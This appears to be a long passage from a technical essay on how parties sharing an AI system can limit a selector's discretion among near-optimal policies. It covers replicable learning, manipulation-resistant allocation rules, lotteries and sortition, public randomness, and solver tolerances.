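Computer scientists have studied this problem since Gat and Goldwasser introduced pseudo-deterministic algorithms in 2011. Such an algorithm uses random numbers but almost always gives the same answer. If A(x, r) is its answer to problem x with random numbers r, then for two independent draws

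Pr[A(x, r₁) = A(x, r₂)] ≥ 1 − 1/poly(n),

where n is the size of the problem and poly(n) is a polynomial in n.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) adds a prover whom the checker doesn't trust. An honest prover can get the checker to output the canonical solution with probability at least 2/3. Whatever a dishonest prover does, the checker outputs either that solution or a rejection, again with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the exchange makes errors rarer, so a dishonest selector could block the process but would have almost no chance of passing off another policy as the required one.

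Some problems have efficient proofs of this kind. For example, two networks may match in many ways, and Goldwasser and colleagues show how a prover can convince a checker in a fixed number of rounds that a particular match comes first in dictionary order. They also show that fixed-round proofs are unlikely to exist for NP-complete problems, which include finding a feasible solution to a general integer program. If such proofs existed, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes, would collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists doubt. Proofs with more rounds are possible, but the prover may need far more computing power than it takes to find a solution.

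A priority order is easier to check when the parties share a world model and allow randomisation. It then requires solving one convex problem per party, each with its own upper bound that a checker can verify. Apart from small numerical errors, one extra certificate per party is enough. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) looks for problems in which checking that a solution is canonical takes much less work than finding one.

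Requiring a canonical answer can make an easy problem hard. In the Find1 problem from *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026), an algorithm must find the position of any 1 in a list of N digits, at least half of which are 1s. Checking random positions takes at most two tries on average. If the algorithm must return the same position on almost every run, the number of tries it needs grows at least as fast as √N.

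### When the world model comes from data

Two operators who follow the same rule may get different policies if they estimate the world model from different data. *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard for this situation that researchers now call replicability. A learning algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs with the same random numbers, but separate data from the same source, give different answers with probability at most ρ.

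*Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2023) applied the standard to reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy by trying out actions. In one example, a standard algorithm learned to move around a grid with two goals. One run produced a policy more likely to reach the left goal, and another run produced one more likely to reach the right. If the goals belonged to different parties, chance variation in the data would determine which party the policy favored. Eaton and colleagues avoid this by rounding the estimated values to a randomly placed grid of numbers that both runs share, so that small differences in the data usually disappear.

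Replicability needs more data. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, found a method whose data requirement grows roughly as

S²A/(ρ²ε²),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The best earlier method that had to explore for itself needed data in proportion to S⁷A⁷. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs data in proportion to SA, so with 1,000 states replicability multiplies the requirement by about 1,000, and by more when ρ is small. Hopkins and colleagues prove that some growth with S² is unavoidable. Their method also takes too much computing to be practical, and the efficient version needs data in proportion to S³A. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the standard to a class of problems in which the learner doesn't treat every state separately.

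A replicable algorithm can still give a different policy for every seed. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that two runs of such an algorithm can share their randomness through a common seed. A selector who picks that seed can try several and keep the one that gives the most convenient policy. To prevent this, the parties would need a seed that none of them controls.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, limit the number of possible policies across all seeds. In each state, their planner goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose estimated value is within a tolerance r of the best, having drawn r at random beforehand. Errors in the data can change a decision only if r is very close to the true difference in value between an action and the best one. If the system can collect data from any state directly,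 then with high probability the result is one of at most SAH + 1 policies, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, that is 5,001 policies out of a possible 5¹⁰⁰⁰.

The fixed order of actions is a hidden priority order. If action 1 helps A, action 2 helps B and both are within the tolerance, the planner always takes action 1. In experiments on three standard control tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger tolerance made performance steadier but less accurate. They describe perfect replicability, where only one policy is possible, as unattainable even for simple problems.

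### Reports tailored to the rule

Parties that know the rule can adapt their reports to it. Suppose the selector uses leximin and A reports half its true value for each hour. This halves every policy's Nash product, so a 1% tolerance still accepts the same band. But A now looks worse off than B at every point in the band, so leximin gives A 55 hours. B can respond by reporting a quarter of its true values, which moves the result to B's end of the band. Scaling reports this way has no effect if leximin compares the parties' positions within their ranges, though a party can still misreport which outcomes it prefers.

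*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) shows that approximation can badly damage honest reporting. VCG auctions, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, choose the allocation with the highest total declared value and set payments so that each bidder's profit rises and falls with that total. Bidders have no reason to lie as long as the auction finds the best allocation.

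The best allocation is often too hard to compute, so an auctioneer might use an approximate algorithm with the same payment formula. Nisan and Ronen prove that under any "reasonable" algorithm of this kind, meaning one that gives an item to a bidder if nobody else wants it, honesty is no longer always the best strategy. In their simplest example, Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. A faulty algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid less than Bob, but Bob would then want to bid less than Alice. Carol, who values the item least, may end up with it.

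In these auctions, a bidder gains from lying only if the lie helps the algorithm find a better allocation. Nisan and Ronen therefore let bidders report honestly and submit an appeal, in which they suggest different inputs for the algorithm to try. The auctioneer uses the new result only if it has a higher total value according to the original reports. Parties to an AI policy could similarly appeal by proposing policies with higher scores. But without the payments, a party's interests don't match the agreed score, so it would propose only improvements that help itself.

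The best measurements come from university course allocation. In *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, or A-CEEI, students receive nearly equal budgets of artificial money. The algorithm sets course prices, and each student gets the best timetable they can afford. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) made the algorithm much faster by letting it adjust each student's budget by about 1% to match demand to the available places. These adjustments depend on what students report, and they often decide who gets the last place on a popular course.

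Students can exploit a fixed selection rule. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last place on a computing course, and a cheap economics course is exactly full. Bob falsely lists economics as his second choice. If he didn't get the computing place, he could afford economics and would push it over capacity. The algorithm avoids this by adjusting the budgets so that Bob gets the computing place.

Budish and colleagues ran an automated search for profitable false reports at three business schools. At one with about 500 students, it found 21 who could gain, by an average of 13.5% of their utility. They then ranked the students at random and added a constraint that prevented anyone from envying a student ranked below them. The search still found 15 students who could gain, by an average of 8.5%, and some of the new false reports worked only because of the constraint. A student could downgrade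 a course with unlimited places, which she was sure to get anyway, to appear envious of someone else. Under a stricter constraint that took account of such courses, only one student could gain, by 0.02%.

At the other two schools, the search found at most one student who could gain under any version of the algorithm. The search covered only simple changes to the reports, so students might find others, but it also used more information than a student would normally have. Budish and one of his co-authors are founding directors of the company that sells the software, so independent tests would be useful. But the results at the first school show that adjustments of about 1% can be worth much more than 1% to someone who knows how the algorithm makes them.

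The algorithm also has its own selection rule, which picks the budget adjustment with the smallest total budget when several work equally well. Budish and colleagues say this guarantees a unique solution, but the rule alone doesn't exclude ties, because two adjustments can have the same total. They note that in the example with Alice and Bob, the rule slightly favors Alice when the economics course has a spare place.

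### Discretion in writing the rule

A sceptic could object that a written rule only moves the discretion to an earlier stage, since someone has to choose between leximin, least energy and the rest. This objection is strong for a one-off policy. If the drafter already knows everyone's utilities, choosing between "A first" and "B first" is the same as choosing whether A gets 55 hours or 45.

If the parties instead renew the policy every month, a selector who is free to choose can give A 55 hours each time, which adds up to 60 extra hours a year. Under the least-energy rule, A gets five extra hours when its jobs use less energy than B's and loses five when they use more. If A's jobs use less energy in seven months out of twelve, A ends the year only 10 hours ahead. If they always use less, A gets the full 60 hours, as it would from a biased selector. But B can work this out before agreeing and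 ask for another rule or something in return.

When the parties fix the rule therefore matters more than how they word it. They are best protected if they fix it before anyone reports utilities and while they are still unsure whom it will help. They can also test it on past cases with A's and B's data swapped, which would quickly reveal the bias in a rule like "A first".

The parties probably cannot write a rule that never needs changing. Budish and colleagues worked on their algorithm for more than a year without foreseeing the trick that their automated search eventually found. The parties will need some way to close loopholes, and whoever controls the changes gains some of the selector's discretion. Requiring everyone's consent would limit that power, but it would also let a party that profits from a loophole block the change that would close it.

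## Lotteries over acceptable policies

A deterministic rule has to favour one of two identical parties who want the same indivisible place, but a lottery can give each an equal chance. The parties agree on a probability for each acceptable policy, someone draws a random number, and the operator uses the corresponding policy.

A lottery over policies is different from a single randomised policy. Suppose A and B share a machine for 100 hours. If a lottery assigns all the hours with one coin toss, one party gets 100 hours and the other gets none. If a single policy tosses a coin for each hour, each party has about a 73% chance of getting between 45 and 55 hours. Both methods give each party 50 hours on average, but the hourly tosses tend to even out.

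### When a lottery only adds luck

If the parties share a world model and allow randomised policies, they rarely need a lottery. Take two acceptable policies, π₁ and π₂, and let π be the single policy that takes each action with the average of their frequencies. Each party's gain under π is the average of its gains under the other two. Weighted sums, the smallest gain and the logarithm of the Nash product are all concave functions of the gains, so for any of these scores

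W(π) ≥ ½W(π₁) + ½W(π₂) ≥ W* − ε,

and π is acceptable too.

If the parties draw A's hours at random from the range of 45 to 55 that a 1% tolerance on the Nash product allows, A gets 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. They could instead choose 50, which has the highest Nash product and carries no risk.

A lottery can also waste some of the available gains. In the data centre, tossing a coin between the two ends of the acceptable range gives the hospital an expected gain of 5.60 and the university 2.11. A mix of "balanced" and "university first" gives the hospital 5.66 and the university the same 2.11.

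Lotteries are useful when the parties can't average policies. If the 100 hours come in indivisible blocks of 55 and 45, no deterministic policy gives each party 50 hours, but tossing a coin for the larger block does so on average. Parties who reject randomised policies as hard to explain might still accept a single draw at the start, because staff then follow a deterministic policy and can look up what it will do.

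### Four ways to run the draw

Demeulemeester and colleagues worked out how to run such lotteries when there are too many acceptable policies to list. They begin with all-or-nothing outcomes, where a party's utility is its probability of getting what it wants.

Some parties get what they want under every acceptable policy and some under none, so the draw matters only to the rest. To identify them, the solver finds one optimal solution and then tries to reverse each party's outcome without lowering the score. This takes at most one extra solve per party. Collecting acceptable policies only until every party has been served at least once can give the wrong answer. If there are three acceptable policies, each serving a different pair out of three parties, this method stops after two policies. It then misclassifies the party served by both as always winning, even though the third policy does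 not serve it.

To see how the rules differ, suppose A, B and C each want their own job to run overnight. Four policies are acceptable: run only A's job, only B's, only C's, or both B's and C's.

The uniform rule gives every acceptable policy the same probability, so A has a 25% chance and B and C have 50% each. The rule is easy to explain but hard to compute, because Demeulemeester and colleagues know of no general method that avoids counting all the policies. A party's chance depends on how the developer describes the options. If the developer adds a second version of "B and C together" that differs only in which processor runs which job, A's chance falls to 20%.

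Leximin, applied to the parties' chances, selects a coin toss between A's job and the joint run, which gives everyone a 50% chance. In larger problems, the program starts with a short list of acceptable policies and finds the best lottery over that list. This calculation also gives each party a weight, which measures how much raising that party's chance would improve the result. The program then looks for the acceptable policy with the highest total weight. If that policy would improve the lottery, the program adds it to the list and repeats. If not, no other lottery over acceptable policies can raise the lowest chance. The program then fixes the chances of the parties who cannot do better and moves on to the others.

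The Nash rule maximises the product of the parties' chances. If A's job runs with probability p and the joint run with probability 1 − p, the product is p(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/3. This gives A a one-third chance and B and C two thirds each. The program can use the same kind of search, weighting each party by one divided by its current chance. A's weight is 3 and the others' are 1.5, so A's job and the joint run each have a weighted total of 3. The lottery is optimal because no policy's total exceeds 3, the number of parties. This is the same condition on ratios that gave the square-root bound.

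Random serial dictatorship uses a priority order drawn at random. A comes first a third of the time and gets its job run. Otherwise B or C comes first, and the two share the night. The chances are the same as under the Nash rule in this example, though they can differ in others. Computing the exact chances is very hard in general, but drawing one outcome is easy because the solver handles only one ranking.

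### Fair shares

Individual fair share requires that each of the n parties affected by the draw has a chance of at least 1/n. The uniform rule violates this condition because it gave A, one of three parties, only a 25% chance. Demeulemeester and colleagues compare the rules on this condition and several stronger ones.

| Rule | A's chance | B's and C's chances | Individual fair share? | Fair share for like-minded groups? | Fair share for coalitions? | Pareto optimal? |
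|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 50% | No | No | No | No |
| Leximin | 50% | 50% | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random serial dictatorship | 33% | 67% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | 33% | 67% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The uniform rule isn't Pareto optimal because it sometimes runs B's or C's job alone when both could run. Random serial dictatorship never leaves out a job that could run alongside the others, but in some problems another lottery would give some parties a better chance without hurting anyone. All four rules meet the basic requirement of ignoring the parties' names, but a solver that always returns the same solution doesn't.

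The condition on like-minded groups matters if nine parties want one policy and a tenth wants another. Leximin gives each policy a 50% chance, while the Nash rule and random serial dictatorship give the nine parties' policy a 90% chance, in proportion to the group's size.

That sounds fairer if the nine are separate organisations. But a single party could register nine times, which would raise its chance from 50% to 90% under the Nash rule and random serial dictatorship but leave it at 50% under leximin. This reverses the result for divisible hours, where a party gained from splitting under leximin because each half looked poor. The parties need to agree on who counts as a separate party before they choose a rule.

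### When outcomes are not all or nothing

Parties often care how much they get, not just whether they get something. Demeulemeester and colleagues point out that a set of optimal solutions may contain no suitable disagreement point from which to measure gains. For example, if two parties divide a fixed total and every division is optimal, no division is worse for both than another.

They replace the disagreement point with the worst utility each party can receive within the acceptable set, which is the bottom of that party's range. The Nash rule then maximises the product of

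(expected utility − lowest acceptable utility).

The counterpart of leximin compares the parties' positions within their ranges, using expected utilities.

Suppose one schedule gives A and B 50 hours each, another gives A 100 and B 24.9, and both are acceptable. Under both rules, a fair coin decides between them, so A gets 75 hours on average and B gets 37.45. Each party can expect half of what it could gain from the draw, which is 25 hours for A but only about 12.5 for B. The rules also don't correct an imbalance that all the acceptable policies share. If every acceptable policy gives one party at least 90 hours and another only 10, the lottery will too.

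All of these methods except the bonus method for priority orders also work for near-optimal policies if the search accepts any score of at least (1 − ε)W*. Demeulemeester and colleagues prefer this minimum score to an earlier kidney-exchange method that traded fairness against solution quality, because that method could include very poor solutions in the lottery.

### Tests on kidney exchanges

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Demeulemeester and colleagues simulated exchanges with 10 to 70 patient–donor pairs, using 50 cases of each size based on characteristics of the US population. They allowed swaps among two or three pairs and maximised the number of transplants. For each rule, they found the lowest chance of a transplant among patients whom the draw could affect, and compared it with the highest minimum chance any lottery could achieve.

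For comparison, finding one optimal solution takes 0.029 seconds. The times in the table exclude the 1.046 seconds needed to work out which patients the draw could affect, a step the uniform rule can skip.

| Rule | Lowest chance compared with the best achievable | Average time with 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Below 5% in 30 of the 50 cases with 70 pairs | 115.5 s |
| Random serial dictatorship | At least 40% in every case | 0.054 s |
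| Leximin | 100% by definition | 1.7 s |
| Nash | Close to 100% on average | 14.4 s |

These percentages are relative to the best achievable lowest chance. If that were 30%, a patient at 5% of it would have a 1.5% chance of a transplant. Shuffling the variables before running the solver was even worse than the uniform rule. In almost every case with 70 pairs, it left at least one patient below 5% of the best achievable lowest chance.

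The uniform results are approximate because the researchers stopped the solver after it found 1,000 solutions, so some of the unfairness may come from which solutions it found first. The time for serial dictatorship covers a single draw. If patients wanted to know their chances beforehand, estimating them from 1,000 draws would take nearly a minute.

The Nash rule's time varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 41 seconds. It was slower still in one group of scheduling problems with 25 jobs, averaging 142 seconds, compared with 6.6 for leximin and 2.5 for serial dictatorship. In the scheduling tests, serial dictatorship also did about as well as leximin and Nash did on each other's measures. It looks like a sensible default for parties who need a quick answer. Leximin takes only a little longer and protects the worst-off party better.

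### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers of citizens' assemblies already use such lotteries to choose people, a practice known as sortition. They invite thousands of people at random and select a panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others, so the organisers set quotas. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. Many possible panels meet the quotas, so the organiser, like a selector, has to choose among acceptable options.

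Older programs added volunteers one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to cause a problem with the quotas later. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) compared leximin with the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had been using. In the largest of the paper's ten cases, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%.

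The older program tended to pass over people with several characteristics that were common among the volunteers, so the same kinds of people would probably have been left out of one assembly after another, even though every selection was random. If an operator tells the parties only that it chose a policy at random, they still don't know whether they had a fair chance.

Leximin took 67 minutes in the largest case and a few minutes or less in most of the others. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used it to select more than 40 panels. According to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), organisers also used a sortition algorithm to choose the members of the German citizens' assembly on nutrition.

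For a 2020 assembly in Michigan, the organisers held the draw in public because volunteers can't see what happens inside a computer. They turned leximin's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the winning panel's number. Volunteers could count how many panels on the list included them, so someone on 50 panels knew they had a 5% chance of being selected.

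Making such a list means rounding each panel's probability to a multiple of 1/1,000. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia proved in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* that, with k people on a panel and m panels on the list, this can be done without changing anyone's chance of selection by more than k/m. For 40 people and 1,000 panels, this bound is four percentage points, which could cut a 5% chance to 1%. In 11 real cases, however, their best method lowered the smallest chance by at most 0.21 percentage points.

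A list of AI policies could be much simpler. For all-or-nothing outcomes, a lottery over at most n + 1 policies can produce any achievable set of chances for n parties. The operator could publish each policy with its certificate, and the parties could check the whole lottery before the draw.

### Choosing between lotteries with the same chances

Even after the parties agree on everyone's chances, the selector may have several lotteries to choose from. Suppose a policy can run jobs for any two of four parties, A, B, C and D, and each party should have a 50% chance. The selector could toss a coin to decide whether to run jobs for A and B or for C and D. It could also pair A with C and B with D, and toss a coin between those pairs. If A and B are allies, the first lottery runs both of their jobs or neither, while the second always runs exactly one.

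De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that the usual leximin programs leave this choice to details of the software. They propose using the lottery with the most entropy. If λⱼ is the probability of panel j, they maximise

−Σ λⱼ log λⱼ.

Exactly one lottery does this. Unless the organisers also set each person's chance of being selected, it is the uniform rule, which gives every valid panel the same probability.

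Organisers can describe the method as drawing the right number of people at random, discarding the panel if it breaks a quota, and repeating until one passes. Doing this directly would take far too long, so the program first counts how many valid panels it could complete from each partial panel. It then adds or skips each volunteer with probability proportional to these counts, and discards any panel that breaks a quota the counts left out. It drew a panel in 78 of 86 real cases.

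People's chances were less equal than under leximin. The table shows averages for the 47 cases that all the methods could handle, along with the median for the lowest chance. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same chance.

| | Older program | Maximum entropy | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance, average | 2.1% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Lowest chance, median | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
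| Highest chance, average | 87.6% | 90.9% | 97.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.505 | 0.478 | 0.441 |

In return, the maximum-entropy panels were more varied. Leximin's panels contained about 10% fewer distinct combinations of characteristics. The researchers also removed one quota and checked how often the panels still met it. In many of these tests, none of the panels in leximin's lottery met the removed quota.

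De Azevedo and Gölz also offer a compromise that takes everyone's chances from leximin and then finds the highest-entropy lottery that gives those chances. In the four-party example, it would give each of the six possible pairs a one-in-six chance. The compromise kept nearly all the extra variety, but it took more computing and worked in only 48 of the 86 cases. In at least one of their examples, the program ran out of time while people's chances were still some way from leximin's.

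The compromise seems better suited to AI policies than the uniform rule. A panel is a set of named people, so everyone can agree on whether two panels are different. But two policies can differ only in details that affect nobody, and the uniform rule would still count them separately. Under the compromise, counting the same option twice can change which parties win together, but not any party's chance of winning.

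Volunteers may also lie about their characteristics to improve their chances of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz report an earlier proof that, as the pool grows, dishonest volunteers can raise their chances by almost 100 percentage points under leximin or the Nash rule. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) calculates how much groups of dishonest volunteers can gain under these rules. Under certain assumptions, the uniform rule resists such lies as well as any method can. These results may not carry over to AI policies, because a party's report can also change which policies are acceptable.

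### Who draws the random number

A lottery offers little protection if the operator can draw again in private. With the blocks of 55 and 45 hours, a fair coin gives A the larger block half the time. An operator who tosses the coin up to three times, stopping as soon as A wins, raises A's chance to 87.5%.

The remedy in Equality by Lot's *Criteria for the acceptability of an allotment procedure* (2019) is to publish the full procedure first, then draw in public exactly once and announce the result immediately. Lottery machines can do this for an assembly but are cumbersome for a policy that the parties renew every month.

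Parties who don't trust one another can use a commit-and-reveal scheme instead. Each party secretly picks a long random number and publishes a hash of it, a code that anyone can compute from the number but nobody can feasibly reverse. Once all the hashes are public, the parties reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes. They add the numbers, divide the sum by the number of entries on the list, and use the remainder to pick an entry. As long as one party chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, every entry is practically equally likely.

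The last party to reveal its number can work out the result before anyone else. Suppose it refuses to reveal whenever it would lose, and the others agree to start again. In a fair draw between two parties, being able to do this once raises its probability of winning from 50% to 75%. The parties can prevent this by agreeing in advance that anyone who withholds a number forfeits the draw.

A public randomness beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched one in 2013. The parties publish their list of policies and agree to pick one using, for example, the first number the beacon publishes after noon on Monday. The operator can't redraw, because everyone knows which number counts and can look it up. The parties still have to trust whoever runs the beacon, although some beacons split the work among several organisations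 so that no single one controls the result.

The list, including its order, has to be final before the number appears. Otherwise, the operator could move its favourite policy to the winning position. The parties can also use the beacon's number to seed the solver or to rank themselves for random serial dictatorship, provided they have already fixed the model and everyone's reports.

### Fairness before and after the draw

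A fair draw can still produce a lopsided result. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) gives the example of a population in which half the people are graduates. A uniform draw represents graduates and non-graduates equally on average but could produce a panel of only graduates. Quotas prevent this by restricting which panels can enter the lottery.

Parties to an AI policy can protect themselves by requiring every policy in the lottery to pass the check on its own. If they applied the check to expected gains instead, they could accept a coin toss that gives all 100 hours to either A or B. Each party's expected gain would be 50, for a Nash product of 2,500, which is higher than the 2,475 they get by taking one block each. But one party would end up with nothing, and the product of the actual gains would be zero. The parties can also set a minimum that every policy in the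 lottery must guarantee each of them.

Luck matters less when the parties draw more often. If A and B toss a coin for the larger block every month, A gets 600 hours a year on average, with a standard deviation of about 17. A selector who always favoured A would give it 660. If the parties took turns, each would get exactly 600. When they decide only once, they can't take turns and later draws can't make up for a bad result, so dividing the benefit or compensating the loser is better where possible.

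Expected utility already takes risk into account, which is one argument for ignoring the result of a single draw. If 50, 45 and 55 are A's utilities, and A maximises expected utility, A is by definition indifferent between a certain 50 and a coin toss between 45 and 55. But A's willingness to accept that risk for itself doesn't settle whether it is fair for A to end up with 55 and B with 45.

A lottery assures the loser that nobody chose the result to hurt them. De Azevedo and Gölz cite the philosophers Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone, who value lotteries because they keep bad reasons out of choices between equally acceptable options. This argument is weaker when the options are only nearly equal. If a draw replaces an even split of 50 hours each with a schedule that gives A 100 and B 24.9, B can reasonably object that the second schedule scored lower and was eligible only because of the tolerance.

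## Setting the tolerance: computing cost against room for favouritism

The parties could have excluded that second schedule from the draw by agreeing on a smaller tolerance. But certifying a policy at a smaller tolerance takes more computation, and how much more depends on the method.

The parties can use the square-root bound to estimate how much computing to a smaller tolerance reduces the possible shift. On a flat frontier, reducing the shift from 10% to 1% requires a tolerance 100 times smaller, but at a corner, a tenfold reduction requires a tolerance only 10 times smaller.

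### How the work grows

If the parties share a world model and allow randomised policies, an interior-point method can usually make the tolerance ε 100 times smaller with little extra computation. The standard upper bound on the number of steps grows with log(1/ε), so each 100-fold reduction adds only a few steps. Progress is even faster near the optimum. *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods* (Rothberg, 2026) describes these methods as locally quadratically convergent, which means that each step near the optimum roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and then 0.00000001.

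First-order methods such as PDHG take many more steps, but each step takes little computation. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) describes a basic version whose error after k steps is proportional to 1/k, so an error 100 times smaller can take 100 times as many steps. On linear programs, a solver that occasionally restarts from its latest solution does better, because its work also grows with log(1/ε), though the multiplier depends on the problem.

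Long planning horizons increase the computation needed. Grand-Clément notes that the work most algorithms need to solve a discounted decision process grows with 1/(1 − γ), so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases that work about tenfold.

Learning from samples takes far more computation. The typical error in an average of N independent results is proportional to 1/√N, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², as in the formula from Hopkins and colleagues. A tolerance 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples. The number of samples grows as 1/δ⁴ in terms of the shift δ, so halving the possible favouritism takes 16 times as many. This assumes that there must be enough samples to estimate the score itself to within the tolerance.

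If the parties rule out randomisation, nobody can usefully predict how long branch and bound will take. In the worst case it has to examine almost every combination of choices. Milani Fard and Pineau show that the worst-case time for an integer program that finds menus of near-optimal actions can double with every additional pair of state and action. Their medical example had 304 pairs, which makes the limit more than 10⁹¹ and the program unusable in practice. Running times can also vary enormously on a single problem, as the SCIP tests showed. The parties therefore can't safely promise a particular tolerance, but they can cap the computing work, accept whatever gap the solver reaches, and work out what a selector could do within that gap.

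### Times measured in 2026

Rothberg ran PDHG on 43 public linear programs at three tolerances. *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (2026) compares nine solvers on 21 problems with quadratic constraints. The table gives that paper's average times for SCS, a first-order solver, and COPT, an interior-point solver. The second column shows the shift each tolerance would allow if applied directly to a two-party Nash product.

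| Solver tolerance | Largest shift in one party's gain | PDHG, relative time | SCS | COPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 1.00 | 63 s | 9.7 s |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 2.29 | 215 s | 9.8 s |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01% | 3.56 | 625 s | 9.9 s |

An interior-point run took 1.16 on the relative scale in the third column and left errors about 1,000 times smaller than PDHG did at its tightest setting. Rothberg's employer sells an interior-point solver, but the quadratic study, which promotes a new first-order solver, found much the same pattern. SCS slowed partly because it failed more often at the tightest tolerance, and each failure counts as a full hour. It solved 16 of the 21 problems at the loosest tolerance and 11 at the tightest, while COPT solved 20 at every tolerance. MOSEK, another interior-point solver, was just as steady, but Gurobi's average rose from 6 to 15 seconds and Clarabel's from 15 to 51.

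The same study also includes something close to a Nash bargain. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets divide a supply of goods. *A Technical Note on the Implementation and Use of PDCS* (2026) gives the standard formula, which maximises

Σ wᵢ log uᵢ,

where wᵢ is buyer i's budget and uᵢ is the buyer's utility. This is the logarithm of a Nash product with the budgets as weights and a fallback of zero. In a version where buyers can also keep some of their money, the new first-order solver took 232 seconds to handle 10 million buyers at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 242 seconds at 10⁻⁶.

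Smaller bargains take much less time to compute. *A Practical GPU-Enhanced Matrix-Free Primal-Dual Method for Large-Scale Conic Programs* (2025) reports that the interior-point solver MOSEK needed about 2 seconds for 100 buyers and 5,000 goods at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With 800,000 buyers, only the study's own first-order method finished, after 76 minutes. An AI policy may take longer to compute than these markets, which divide goods only once, because it may have to plan across many states. Still, when a few parties share a model of moderate size, computing time is a weak reason for a loose tolerance.

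### A solver's tolerance and the parties' tolerance

Interior-point solvers from Gurobi and MOSEK use a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ by default, according to Lu and Tang, while Google's version of PDLP uses 10⁻⁶ and SCS uses 10⁻⁴. *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026) describes 10⁻⁴ as common in academic papers on PDHG and 10⁻⁶ as the usual commercial default. These settings sound stricter than they are for a Nash product. A PDHG solver typically stops when

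gap ≤ ε·(1 + |score| + |bound|),

and the score it works with is the sum of the parties' log gains. In the 100-hour example, that sum is about 7.8, so a setting of 10⁻⁴ permits a gap of about 0.0017. A selector could then shift A's gain by 4% instead of the 1% in the table.

The difference is much larger with many parties. If a million parties have log gains that add up to 500,000, a setting of 10⁻⁶ permits a gap of about 1. On a flat frontier, a selector could use that gap to more than triple one party's gain. The parties can avoid this by stating their tolerance as the largest acceptable fall in the product of their gains and checking the gap themselves, whatever setting the operator uses.

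A solver's answer can also break the constraints slightly. In Rothberg's tests, the largest error in a PDHG solution was typically 0.05 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.0003 at 10⁻⁶. If a certificate's state values violate some inequalities, they may not give a true upper bound. The operator can repair them by adding v/(1 − γ) to every value, where v is the largest shortfall, but this raises the bound by the same amount. When γ is 0.99, a shortfall of 0.0003 adds 0.03 to the bound, which uses up some of the tolerance.

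### Errors in the world model

A certificate measures the gap inside the agreed model, so errors in the model limit what a smaller gap can tell anyone about the real world. Suppose the model gets the logarithm of each party's gain right to within η for every policy. With n parties, it may overrate the chosen policy by nη and underrate the best one by nη. A policy within ε of the best in the model is therefore within

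ε + 2nη

of the best in reality.

With two parties and an η of 0.01 (an error of about 1% in each gain), a 1% tolerance could leave a party's real gain up to 22% above its gain at the true Nash optimum. With perfect optimisation, it could still be up to 20% above, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the model.

Reducing the estimation error takes more data. If the standard deviation of single-trial results is about equal to their mean, averaging 10,000 trials gives a typical error of 1%, and averaging 100 million gives 0.01%. At one trial a minute, 10,000 trials would take about a week and 100 million about 190 years. Simulated trials are faster, but any errors in the simulator also affect their results.

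The 20% figure is a worst case, because it requires the errors to have opposite signs for different policies. If the model overestimated all of A's gains by 1%, the Nash optimum wouldn't change.

Model error may help A in one month and B in the next, but a biased selector can help A every time. So if greater precision takes only a few seconds, the parties should use it even when the gap is already much smaller than the model's error. If it would take months, a fixed selection rule is a quicker way to restrain the selector.

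### Tightening in stages

The parties rarely know in advance how small a tolerance they need, since the shift depends on the shape of the frontier. They can let the solver find out:

1. Before the first run, the parties agree on how wide each party's range may be, how much computing the operator may use, and which selection rule or lottery applies if the computing runs out.
2. The operator solves the problem to a loose tolerance.
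3. The operator proves outer limits on each party's range at that tolerance.
4. If every range is narrow enough, the operator stops. Otherwise, it lowers the tolerance and returns to step 2.

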